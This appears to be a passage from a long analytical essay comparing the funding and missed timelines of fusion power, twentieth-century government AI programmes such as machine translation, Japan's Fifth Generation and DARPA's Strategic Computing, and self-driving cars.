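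Experts made the same mistake. In 1995 the American Institute of Physics reported that a review panel had praised a 100-millionfold increase in fusion power over twenty years. The panel thought that "only a rather modest further extension" of this progress would reach the range needed for ignition. It was arguably right about the physics, since a fivefold improvement in the triple product makes a large difference to *Q*. But a forecaster probably couldn't have learned from the curve that nobody would finish the next machine for decades.

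Inertial confinement has the opposite history. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had a *Q* of only 0.01 in 2013 and 0.03 in 2017. In August 2021 its *Q* jumped to 0.69 because the fuel began to heat itself and the burn spread. In December 2022 NIF produced 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.0 megajoules of laser light. This was a *Q* of 1.5 and the first scientific breakeven in any controlled fusion experiment. By April 2025 NIF had passed breakeven eight times, and its best *Q* was 4.13.

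That April shot released 8.6 megajoules, or about 2.4 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric oven uses in an hour. *Q* compares the energy released only with the laser energy that reaches the target. NIF's lasers, which weren't designed for efficiency, draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. A power plant would also have to repeat the shot several times a second.

### Which parts stalled and which are late

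By the definitions used so far, tokamaks have stalled. Their best triple product has not improved in 31 years, and their best *Q* has not improved in nearly 29. Inertial confinement is late but not stalled. Livermore aimed for ignition around 2010 and achieved it twelve years later, but its results never went a decade without improving. Fusion as a whole is both stalled and late, because the highest *Q* from any method barely moved between 1997 and 2021, and the demonstration power plant that American planners wanted by 2000 still doesn't exist.

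The cause of the tokamak stall affects how bad a sign it is. Physicists stopped building larger tokamaks that could burn deuterium and tritium; they did not spend those decades failing to beat their own record with better machines. Congress ordered TFTR shut in 1997, and JET's last two campaigns with tritium, in 2021 and 2023, aimed for long, steady pulses of the kind ITER will need rather than a higher gain. In 2023, JET released 69 megajoules in a single pulse, compared with 14 in the record-gain pulse of 1997.

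So the stall is weak evidence of a physical barrier and much better evidence about cost. According to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history by the US Congressional Research Service, a new design might cost under $10 million to explore and $10–100 million to test in principle. A machine to extend its performance would cost $100–500 million, and one to develop it for energy would cost $500 million to $3 billion. Each step costs several times as much as the last, as it does under Altman's logarithmic rule for AI. But none of fusion's intermediate steps produces anything a customer will buy, so a government has to pay for all of them.

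### The 1976 plan

Fusion researchers' standard reply to jokes about their missed dates is that nobody gave them the money. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) makes this case in detail. According to Dean, ERDA showed in 1976 how a sequence of machines could put fusion electricity on the grid by 2000, and Congress adopted the goal but never paid for the machines.

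Dean has a stake in this history because he chaired the committee that drew up the plan and later ran Fusion Power Associates, a group that campaigns for fusion. But the plan and the budget records survive, so readers can check most of his account against them.

ERDA described five paths, which it called Logics, and gave each a level of funding and an approximate date for a demonstration plant.

| Path | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
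|---|---|---|
| I: steady research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II: moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III: "aggressive" | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV: accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V: maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

ERDA estimated that the slower path II would cost more than path IV because laboratories would have to pay their staff for another twelve years.

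Path III was the reference case. Its main line was four tokamaks: TFTR in 1981, a machine to test ignition around 1985, an experimental reactor that made net electricity in the early 1990s, and the demonstration plant in 1998. ERDA wanted to develop other designs in parallel, chiefly magnetic mirrors, which try to trap plasma in an open-ended magnetic tube. These alternatives accounted for more than a third of the construction budget.

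High oil prices made energy an urgent issue in the 1970s, and Congress raised annual funding for magnetic fusion from $30 million in 1971 to $312 million in 1977. In 1980 it passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which set 2000 as the date for a demonstration plant. Dean describes the act as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort. Oil prices then fell, President Reagan declared the energy crisis over, and Congress never appropriated the money it had authorized.

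The table below compares two of ERDA's paths with what Congress provided, using Rowberg's inflation figures to convert the actual budgets.

| Fiscal year | Path III, plant in 1998 | Path II, plant about 2005 | Actual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $410 million | $303 million | $325 million |
| 1982 | $755 million | $403 million | $322 million |
| 1986 | $794 million | $506 million | $231 million |
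| 1990 | $746 million | $613 million | $173 million |
| 1995 | $1,041 million | $600 million | $168 million |
| 1998 | $654 million | $683 million | $99 million |

*All figures are in 1978 dollars.*

From 1978 to 1998 Congress provided about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, less than a third of the $15.5 billion in path III. The last big drop came in the mid-1990s. Dean gives the budgets as $365 million in 1995, $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997, not adjusted for inflation. Rowberg's figures for 1995 and 1997 are about $7 million higher. The records differ more for earlier years. *Starpower*, a 1980s study of fusion policy, gives $118 million for 1975, while Rowberg gives $105 million. These differences are all far too small to make up the shortfall.

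A widely shared online chart compares the funding paths in ERDA's 1976 plan with actual budgets and labels the lowest line "fusion never". The chart correctly shows that funding fell far below what the planners wanted, but it makes the plan sound more definite than it was. ERDA wrote that at the slowest pace "a practical fusion power system might never be built", and did not tabulate the yearly cost of that path as it did for the other four. People who cite the chart sometimes add that fusion by 1990 would have required $9 billion a year. ERDA's total for path V averages about $1.5 billion a year in 1978 dollars, or around $5.5 billion in 2012 dollars, so $9 billion could at most describe the peak years.

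The chart also obscures that fusion funding did not start on the "never" path. From 1978 to 1980, actual spending slightly exceeded what path II required. This matches Rowberg's account that the administration chose a slower pace in 1976 and told Congress to expect a plant between 2005 and 2010. The budget fell behind even that schedule only in the 1980s.

### Would the money have been enough?

The budget record shows that Congress did not fund the plan. ERDA's dates were forecasts that depended on that funding, so they were never tested, and it is unknown whether the plan would have worked. Dean writes that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the United States had built the ignition machine that a panel recommended in 1990. Rowberg, who had no programme to defend, says only that a demonstration plant could "possibly" have been running on schedule.

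ERDA's planners were also less confident than people who cite them now. They wrote that the plan was not a road map to follow blindly. They scheduled a review of tokamaks for 1979 and noted that waiting for more results could delay the first plant until 2004, even on path III. The audit office of the US Congress warned lawmakers not to expect fusion to solve the country's near-term or mid-term energy problems (GAO, 1979).

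The best evidence comes from the machines that did get built, starting with TFTR, the first step of the plan. Congress funded it, and it opened in late 1982, about a year and a half late, which is respectable for a large and novel machine. But Congress had expected it to demonstrate scientific breakeven, which requires a *Q* of 1. TFTR did not run on deuterium and tritium until the 1990s, and its best *Q* was 0.28. Dean gives a generous description of this result, writing that TFTR, JET and a similar Japanese machine all reached conditions "approximating" breakeven.

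NIF had the steady support that magnetic fusion lacked, because the US government wanted it for nuclear weapons research. Dean reported in 2004 that ignition was planned for around 2010. The laser was ready in time, but the fuel did not behave as the designers expected, and it took them another twelve years to get more energy from the fuel than the laser delivered. The funding did not keep the project on schedule, but it let the team keep trying until they succeeded.

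ITER is the closest thing to the ignition machine that ERDA wanted by about 1985. Its partners, including the European Union, the United States, Russia, China and Japan, originally planned to start it in 2016. Despite government funding, its start has slipped by eighteen years. The partners now plan to start research in 2034 and introduce tritium in 2039. The eighteen-year figure slightly exaggerates the delay, because the machine that starts in 2034 should be more complete than the one planned for 2016.

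ITER's cost also suggests that ERDA's estimates were too low. The 1976 plan budgeted $400 million for the tokamak that would test ignition and $800 million for the experimental reactor after it, or about $2 billion and $4 billion in today's money. ITER's partners expect to spend more than €20 billion on it, though it will generate no electricity. Some of the extra cost comes from dividing the work among so many governments. Even so, the plan's full budget would probably have run out long before a demonstration plant opened.

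Some of the money would have gone to designs that have since fallen far behind. ERDA thought a magnetic mirror might become a demonstration plant by 2004. The best mirror in Wurzel and Hsu's tables, a Russian machine in 2007, had a triple product about 1/600 of TFTR's. Mirrors lost their funding too, so this isn't a fair test of the design, but a large programme would have had to divide its money among different designs, and many of them would have failed.

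On balance, underfunding explains much of the delay but not all of it. With more money, physicists would very probably have built an ignition machine decades ago, and tokamak progress might never have stalled. But a working power station by 2000 looks unlikely at any of the budgets that ERDA proposed.

This makes fusion a poor counter-example to the claim that sustained, heavy investment eventually produces results. From 1951 to 2000 the United States spent $15.8 billion on magnetic fusion in 2000 dollars. That is about $30 billion today, or what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure in roughly nine months. Fusion is a much better counter-example to step 3 of the argument from investment, the claim that funding will continue. Congress kept praising the goal of fusion power but cut the budget once oil was cheap and the goal looked several decades away.

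### How the date moved

Congressional committees kept asking officials when fusion would be ready, so the answers are on record. Most of the entries below come from Rowberg, and the 1990 date for a demonstration plant comes from Dean.

| Year of forecast | What was supposed to happen | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Proof that fusion is feasible | 1977–78 | 10–11 |
| 1971 | Proof that fusion is feasible | 1980 | 9 |
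| 1974 | Demonstration plant | Late 1990s | About 25 |
| 1976, slower funding | Demonstration plant | 2005–2010 | 29–34 |
| 1980 | Demonstration plant | 2000 | 20 |
| 1984 | Practical fusion power | 2024–2034 | 40–50 |
| 1990 | Demonstration plant | 2025 | 35 |
| 2000 | Commercial plant | Up to 2050 | Up to 50 |

Between 1974 and 1990, the expected date of a demonstration fusion plant slipped by more than 25 years, so the plant was further away in 1990 than it had been in 1974. This was partly because the budget had collapsed, and officials were sensibly revising their forecasts in response. But the feasibility dates of 1967 and 1971 were missed before the cuts, so they are the clearest evidence against the forecasters.

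After 1995 the US government stopped setting a target date for fusion power. That year's review panel had still endorsed a demonstration plant by about 2025 and commercial plants by about 2040, if the money was available. The plan it examined required $366 million in 1996, rising to $860 million a few years later. Congress provided $244 million and told the programme to concentrate on science.

*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda et al., 2023) tried to measure the pattern by fitting straight lines to 45 statements about how far off fusion was. The lines fit poorly, so their slopes are weak evidence of whether fusion has been getting closer. The collection also counts quoted jokes as forecasts, which is a serious problem because the study is testing whether the joke is true. The slopes in the text are the reverse of those in the table. One author also has a fusion start-up. The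 congressional record is smaller and covers only one country, but at least it consists of dates that officials gave to Congress, which funded them.

### Private money

Investors have started to provide the fusion funding that governments would not. Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026. After inflation, that is nearly three times what Congress spent on magnetic fusion in 1977, its peak year. The figures aren't quite comparable, because companies may take years to spend what they raise, and the money is spread across many competing designs.

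Most of these companies have avoided the approaches with the best results. Wurzel and Hsu explain that the companies expect other designs to be cheaper and easier to turn into a product, even though the plasma physics is less advanced. In 2022 Zap Energy, which squeezes a thin column of plasma with an electric current, achieved a triple product about 660 times lower than TFTR's. In 2021 TAE Technologies, which spins plasma into a ring that makes much of its own magnetic field, achieved one about 3,400 times lower. TAE's triple product had improved nearly sixtyfold in four years, so it may catch up quickly, though tokamaks also improved quickly at that stage.

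Helion, an American company, made one of the boldest promises in 2023, when it agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant starting in 2028. The promise is difficult to assess from outside because Wurzel and Hsu, who rely mainly on peer-reviewed results, list nothing from Helion's recent machines in their tables. The 2028 date also leaves almost no time to solve unexpected problems like those that delayed NIF.

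Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is taking the more conventional route. Its SPARC machine is a tokamak with much stronger magnets than ITER's, which allow it to be much smaller. SPARC's stated goal is to produce at least twice as much energy from fusion as its plasma absorbs from heating. Wurzel and Hsu listed it for 2027, a later date than they gave in 2021. Hsu works for Lowercarbon Capital, an investment firm, so he isn't a neutral observer of private fusion.

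SPARC is therefore the first good test of the funding defence in a generation. If it exceeds *Q* = 1 within a year or two of its target, that will suggest tokamaks stalled mainly because nobody paid for the next one. If it runs for years without doing so, as NIF did, the defence will look much weaker. Neither result would show whether anyone can sell fusion electricity at a profit, and large plants built one at a time tend to get cheaper only slowly.

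## Earlier waves of AI funding, 1954 to 1993

Between 1954 and 1993, governments funded three large efforts to build machines that could translate, reason or drive. None reached its main goal on time, although two ran for the full ten years that their planners had wanted. Fusion researchers can say that Congress never paid for their plan, but AI researchers who missed their targets in the twentieth century often can't blame a lack of funding. Researchers call the slumps in funding that followed such disappointments AI winters, and sceptics cite them as a warning about the current boom.

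### Machine translation

In January 1954 a team from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated several dozen Russian sentences into English. The program contained 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the team had chosen sentences that suited it. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, suggested that machines might be translating important kinds of text within three to five years.

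American agencies wanted to read Soviet science, so the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid for about a decade of machine translation research. Progress then slowed as researchers met what the historian John Hutchins (2014) calls "semantic barriers". The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the best-known example in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader knows this pen is an enclosure because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. No dictionary or grammar contains that fact, and a translator needs countless others like it.

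In October 1963 the agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and by April 1964 it had set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), includes an experiment in which people read the same Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, an Air Force computer's translation, and the computer's translation corrected by a human editor. The table shows how much worse readers did with the two machine versions than with the human one.

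| | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, uncorrected | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These gaps are smaller than the report's reputation suggests. A physicist could evidently get something from the raw output, but it was tiring to read. One company's system printed several possible meanings for a word and left the reader to choose, so a list of seeds taken into space included "onion/bow", because Russian uses the same word for both.

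In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown's team tried to produce useful machine translations and had to employ editors to correct the output. The edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The Air Force's machine translation service took 109 days on average to deliver a document, mostly because of editing, production and queues.

ALPAC also found little demand for machine translation. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month. ALPAC's chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* reports that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research over ten years, compared with roughly $13 million a year on all its translation, so even a perfect machine would have taken some time to pay for itself.

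The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that "none is in immediate prospect". It still wanted some research to continue. Pierce wrote separately to make this clear, because colleagues feared that agencies would read the report as a reason to stop all of it. He recommended $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which was more than the average of $2 million a year that the government had been spending.

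The agencies largely stopped funding machine translation. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that by 1967 only a few American institutions still had projects, among them Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA. Hutchins (1996) wrote that substantial American funding disappeared for some twenty years, but his short history *Machine Translation* says that most research funding ended for a decade. The Air Force kept using its machine until 1970 and then bought a better one, because some readers preferred a rough translation now to a good one later.

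Britain also reassessed AI in 1973, when the applied mathematician James Lighthill surveyed the field for the country's Science Research Council. He judged that its results fell far short of its promises and blamed the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers ten options at each step has 100,000 sequences to check in a five-step puzzle, but a thousand trillion in a fifteen-step problem. Methods that impressed people on toy problems therefore failed on real ones. The council reduced its support to only a handful of universities, and the government didn't fund the field on a large scale again until 1983, when it was worried about Japan.

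### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began its Fifth Generation project in 1982. The name implied a successor to computers built on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then very dense chips. The planners wanted machines that could converse, draw on expert knowledge, and translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, leaving people to fix the rest. Machine translation was a large part of the project's motive, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the American programme that followed.

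The project relied on logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer deduces the answer, rather than carrying out steps the programmer has listed. Given the facts that Aiko is Ben's mother and Ben is Chie's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Chie's grandmother. The planners hoped to express language and expert judgement as facts and rules too.

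They expected this to require a huge number of deductions, so they also bet on parallel machines, in which many processors work on different deductions at once. They measured speed in logical inferences per second. The best systems of the early 1980s reached tens of thousands, and the plan called for 100 million to a billion.

By 1992 the engineers had built several parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors, and had passed the lower end of the target. The project had spent about ¥54 billion, or some $400 million. But it had not produced a conversational computer or a translator of the promised quality, and few people wanted the machines. That year the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

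Part of the problem was that ordinary processors kept getting faster. If their speed doubled every eighteen months, they became about a hundred times faster during the project's ten years. A special machine ten times as fast as an ordinary one therefore had a lead of only about five years. Its buyers also had to learn an unfamiliar programming language and give up the huge stock of software that ran on other computers.

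A faster inference machine also couldn't supply the facts and rules a computer would need to follow an office conversation. Nobody had written these down, and it wasn't clear that anybody could. The project is therefore an unusually clear example of a programme that met its performance target but missed its goal. Roland and Shiman credit it with strengthening Japan's computer research, but note that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade.

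### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

The Japanese project alarmed Congress, which made it easier for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, to get money for a rival project. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to pay for better chips, parallel computers and AI software, and then see what they made possible. His superior, Robert Cooper, needed something that members of Congress and generals could picture, so he insisted on an application for each of the armed services, with a schedule.

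DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on the programme from 1983 to 1993, a figure Roland obtained through a freedom-of-information request. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of the programme but later withdrew its funding. The two never got all the records they asked for, but they interviewed most of the key people and had no obvious reason to flatter them.

| Application | What DARPA planned | What happened |
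|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle, for the Army | Drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Followed roads slowly near Denver; cancelled |
| Pilot's Associate, for the Air Force | Five cooperating programs to advise a pilot on routes, threats, tactics and the state of the aircraft | Some useful components; cancelled |
| Battle management, for the Navy | Programs to track the fleet, compare forces, simulate campaigns and draft plans | Two of the five planned for Pacific Fleet headquarters in full operation by the late 1980s |

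In its first public demonstration, in May 1985, the land vehicle covered 1,016 metres of paved road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h. A camera guided it for 870 metres, and it drove the rest without using its vision system. Six months later it reached 10 km/h on straight stretches and rounded a sharp bend.

The vehicle then failed because of the weather and the road surface. Its software searched for the edges of the road, but tree shadows and asphalt patches caused errors, as did the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac. The University of Maryland supplied a series of road-following programs. The first sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. The second was designed for perfectly flat ground, and the third handled hills but not curves. A fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

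The schedule made this worse. Martin Marietta, the main contractor, had to prepare a demonstration every few months, so its engineers wrote whatever software would pass the next one. University researchers rarely got to test riskier ideas on the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon University eventually built its own vehicle, a converted van called Navlab, and kept improving it long after DARPA had cancelled the original.

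Some work that DARPA had advertised less did better. By 1989 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system could recognise a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy, almost as fast as the person talked. Speech recognition met or exceeded the programme's original goals. DART, a planning tool that DARPA added late in the programme, helped the Army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART alone justified everything the programme had spent on AI, but give no calculation to support it.

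The computers also did well. The programme had aimed for a billion arithmetic operations a second by 1992, and in May 1991 a machine that Intel developed with DARPA funding reached 8.6 billion. DARPA's managers gradually shifted from talking about machine intelligence to talking about high-performance computing, where they had results. Few people noticed when Strategic Computing ended in June 1993.

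### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The Navy's programs were expert systems, which apply if-then rules that engineers have drawn from interviews with specialists. DARPA had good reason to favor them in 1983. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to configure computers for its customers, and estimated by the mid-1980s that XCON was saving it $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and companies offered students $30,000 salaries to leave graduate school.

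The difficulty was the time it took to write the rules. MYCIN, an expert system for medical diagnosis, had taken twenty person-years to produce 475 rules, or about 24 rules per person per year. Strategic Computing planned for systems with 30,000 rules, which at MYCIN's rate would take more than 1,200 person-years. Digital's rules also needed constant revision because its products kept changing.

DARPA tried to solve this by paying for a general-purpose "shell", a program that could reason about any subject once it was given the relevant rules. It gave one contract, worth about $1.3 million, to IntelliCorp, a four-year-old company that had first sold genetics software. Another went to Teknowledge, a firm founded by twenty computer scientists, most of them connected to Stanford University. Their products were supposed to plan, handle uncertainty, consider hypothetical situations and explain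 their conclusions. Researchers had demonstrated most of these abilities separately, but nobody managed to combine them in a shell that DARPA's applications could use.

Companies that sold Lisp machines fared worse. These computers had hardware designed for Lisp, the favourite programming language of AI researchers, and typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. From about 1987, cheaper general-purpose workstations ran Lisp well enough that few customers would pay for a special machine. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and its larger rival Symbolics followed in 1993. DARPA had been buying the machines for its researchers just as the rest of the field was giving them up. The Fifth Generation's engineers also lost to general-purpose workstations, despite government backing.

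Expert systems never disappeared. XCON, DART and the Navy's tools worked because each dealt with a narrow subject whose relevant facts were already in a database. The businesses collapsed because investors had paid for something much more general.

### How much money was this?

| Effort | Spending at the time | In today's dollars | Equivalent in days of Anthropic's current spending |
|---|---|---|---|
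| US machine translation, ten years to about 1965 | $20 million | About $220 million | 2 |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | About $400 million | About $1.2 billion | 11 |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | $1.0 billion | About $2.8 billion | 26 |

The last column uses Anthropic's current spending on computing and infrastructure, nearly $40 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic spends more in six weeks than all three efforts spent in total. This somewhat overstates the difference, since part of Anthropic's computing presumably serves paying customers, but correcting for that wouldn't change the result much.

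These programmes were still well funded by the standards of their time. Strategic Computing was meant to triple DARPA's yearly budget for AI research, from $14 million to $44 million. Even with that increase, little of the programme's billion dollars went to AI, because much of the rest paid for chips, computers and vehicles.

The government programmes that people cite as failed attempts to spend heavily on AI had very small budgets by today's standards, which makes them weaker evidence about what very large budgets can do. They are better evidence of how confident people can be when they are wrong, since the planners of 1954 and 1983 didn't think their budgets were too small.

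### Wrong method, too little computing power, or too little patience?

Early withdrawal of money explains the least. It fits machine translation best, because American funding collapsed just when researchers had begun to understand why the problem was hard. It fits Strategic Computing only partly. The 1983 plan called for spending to level off at $150 million a year, but actual spending averaged about $100 million, and budget crises in 1986 and 1987 disrupted many projects. The Fifth Generation, however, had its full ten years and met its speed target but still didn't produce the machines its planners had described. Another five years of the same work would probably have produced faster inference machines that nobody needed.

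A shortage of computing power is still a plausible explanation, even though DARPA's machines beat their targets and its AI software didn't improve to match. The targets were far too low for the methods that eventually worked. Intel's record-breaking machine of 1991 would have needed about 1.1 million years to perform the 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3. No realistic increase in DARPA's budget would have closed a gap of that size. Gwern similarly concludes in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, that it was too early for many of the goals and that the bottlenecks may have been impossible to remove by spending.

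The choice of method also mattered, but it is hard to separate from the shortage of computing. Researchers wrote rules by hand partly because computers were then too slow to learn much from examples. They also lacked the examples, since a system that learns to translate needs millions of sentences with human translations, all in a form a computer can read. In 1966, operators still had to retype printed Russian on a keyboard before a machine could process it.

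Much of the missing text eventually came from the World Wide Web. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the early web with virtually no financial support while Strategic Computing was spending huge sums on AI. DARPA had considered making networking part of the programme, but its manager for networks chose not to join. This is a problem for judging AI's prospects by its budget, because a cheap project in another field removed an obstacle that a billion dollars had not.

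### "The Bitter Lesson"

The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general rule from this history in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and by a large margin. Sutton wrote that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helps in the short run and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and eventually somebody overtakes them with a simpler method that improves as computing gets cheaper.

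The methods Sutton had in mind were search, in which a program examines huge numbers of possibilities, and learning, in which it adjusts itself to fit data or experience. One of his examples is chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching deeply, while many researchers had hoped to win by capturing how people understand the game. Another is speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

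The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that people were still contributing their knowledge, but in different ways. The networks that transformed image recognition can recognise a cat anywhere in a picture because of a structure that human designers chose. People also label the training images and design a suitable network for each kind of problem. Brooks thought a fair comparison should count all this labour and the rising cost of computing, and he doubted that chips would keep improving as they had.

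Brooks is right that learning systems contain a lot of human work. Translation systems, for example, learn from people's translations. But this only partly answers Sutton, because the human work in a learning system achieves much more than the same work spent writing rules by hand. MYCIN's builders needed twenty years of labour to write 475 rules about one branch of medicine, whereas a learning method, once designed, can be applied to any pair of languages for which there is enough text.

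A more serious problem is that the lesson is easier to apply in hindsight. The Fifth Generation's planners also bet on cheap computing and a general method, since machine deduction is a form of search. Had Sutton's essay existed in 1982, it could have encouraged them. DARPA likewise spent heavily on parallel computers. The rule is to avoid filling a program with handmade knowledge, but it doesn't identify which general method will keep improving, or how much computing that method will need before it overtakes the alternatives. Modern scaling laws are an attempt to measure this for one family of methods.

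### What became of the old targets

| Target | Expected | Roughly achieved | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a large vocabulary of natural speech | 1993 | 1997 for dictation; about 2017 for telephone conversation | Statistical models, then neural networks, trained on recordings |
| Translate everyday text usefully without an editor | 1957–1959 | 2006–2016 | Statistical models, then neural networks, trained on existing translations |
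| Drive 50 km across country | 1993 | 2005, but more slowly than planned | Laser scanners, satellite navigation and software that learned to judge terrain |

The dates in the third column are approximate because the original targets were vague. Dictation software for home computers went on sale in 1997, but it worked best for users who had trained it and spoke clearly. Microsoft reported in 2017 that its system transcribed recorded telephone conversations about as accurately as professional transcribers.

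IBM researchers showed around 1990 that a program could learn to translate from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Google launched a free statistical translation service in 2006 and began switching it to neural networks in 2016, after which the output read much more naturally. Dostert's prediction was off by about half a century. It is hard to say whether machine translation stalled in the meantime or improved slowly, because quality was hard to measure. ALPAC complained in 1966 that the government had no reliable way to measure a translation's quality, and researchers had no widely used automatic score until IBM published one in 2002.

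In 2005, before paid driverless taxis existed, a driverless car won a DARPA race over about 212 km of desert at an average of roughly 31 km/h. It covered four times the distance planned in 1983, at half the planned top speed, but it had a detailed list of waypoints and did not have to scout a target.

This record supports the view that people can foresee a technology's direction better than its timing. The delays ranged from about four years to more than fifty, and a forecaster could not have worked out from the original budgets which target would take longest. Translation, which had the earliest start and the boldest prediction, took the longest.

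But only the goals were predictable. People in 1954 correctly expected that machines would translate and that others would find this useful, but they were wrong about the method. So were the planners who backed inference machines, Lisp hardware and general-purpose expert systems, none of which became an important product. An investor who agreed with their goals and bought shares in companies using their methods would have lost nearly everything.

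Speech recognition came closest to meeting its schedule, and DARPA relied least there on choosing the right method in advance. From the late 1980s the field had a common test, which expert-system shells lacked. DARPA's manager for speech, Charles Wayne, gave every group the same recordings and compared their results at annual meetings, so a better approach showed up in the scores within a year.

These three targets are also favourable examples. They are famous partly because they were met, and each is a single task with a fairly clear result. The Fifth Generation's larger ambition, a machine that could reason about whatever its user knew, was much more like AGI. It is not in the table because nobody agreed on what would count as achieving it.

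Even where the machines failed, the spending trained people and equipped laboratories. That had been Kahn's main aim, and its results outlasted the three applications. William Whittaker, whose laboratory at Carnegie Mellon converted the Navlab van in the mid-1980s, led the team whose two vehicles finished second and third in the 2005 desert race.

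## Self-driving cars

In 2009 Google put engineers from the leading teams in DARPA's driverless races to work on a car for public roads. By August 2012 its test cars had driven 300,000 miles under computer control, with an employee ready to take the wheel, and Google reported no accidents while the computer was driving. Companies then spent a decade missing the dates they announced, and several of the best funded gave up just before driverless taxis became common in some American and Chinese cities. It had still been reasonable in 2012 to think that the hard part was over, because tree shadows had been enough to confuse DARPA's vehicle in the 1980s.

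| Year | Company | Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Public driverless rides near Phoenix from October 2020 |
| 2013 | Nissan | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | None |
| 2016 | Ford | A mass-produced taxi with no steering wheel | 2021 | Ford closed its developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| 2016 | Lyft | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | 2021 | Nowhere near |
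| 2016 | Tesla | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Not done by then |
| 2017 | General Motors (GM) | A large taxi service in dense cities | 2019 | GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
| 2018 | Waymo, formerly Google's project | Up to 20,000 new cars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Roughly 70,000 paid trips a day in 2026 |
| 2019 | Tesla | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Some 1,500 registered in Texas in November 2026 |

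Some of these promises were much more ambitious than others. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set limits, such as certain streets or dry weather. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could drive. Ford promised Level 4, and GM's planned city taxi service required no more than that. Tesla's coast-to-coast trip and Lyft's forecast implied something much closer to Level 5.

### What it cost

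The usual estimate of total investment in self-driving cars is about $100 billion by 2022, which Bloomberg attributed to the consultancy McKinsey. Estimates vary widely with what people count. Researchers at the Brookings Institution counted $80 billion in publicly disclosed investments and acquisitions in the three years to June 2017 alone. The news site The Information estimated that thirty leading companies had spent only about $16 billion on development through 2019. Acquisitions can add to the total without funding much development. When Intel bought the driver-assistance firm Mobileye for $15.3 billion in 2017, most of the money went to Mobileye's shareholders rather than to new engineering. The $100 billion is therefore a reasonable measure of investors' commitment, but it probably overstates spending on research.

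Even so, it is more than three times what the United States spent on magnetic fusion in the twentieth century, adjusted for inflation. Investment has also continued. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

Uber was the first of the large investors to leave the field. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and in December 2020 it agreed to transfer its self-driving unit and $400 million to the start-up Aurora in return for shares. The deal valued the unit at about $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before. Because Uber received shares, its accounts showed a gain rather than a write-off.

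Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and Volkswagen about €1.9 billion.

GM's subsidiary Cruise lost its California permit in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. GM ended the taxi project in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Most of that spending had already reduced GM's profits in earlier years, so the final write-offs were much smaller than the total.

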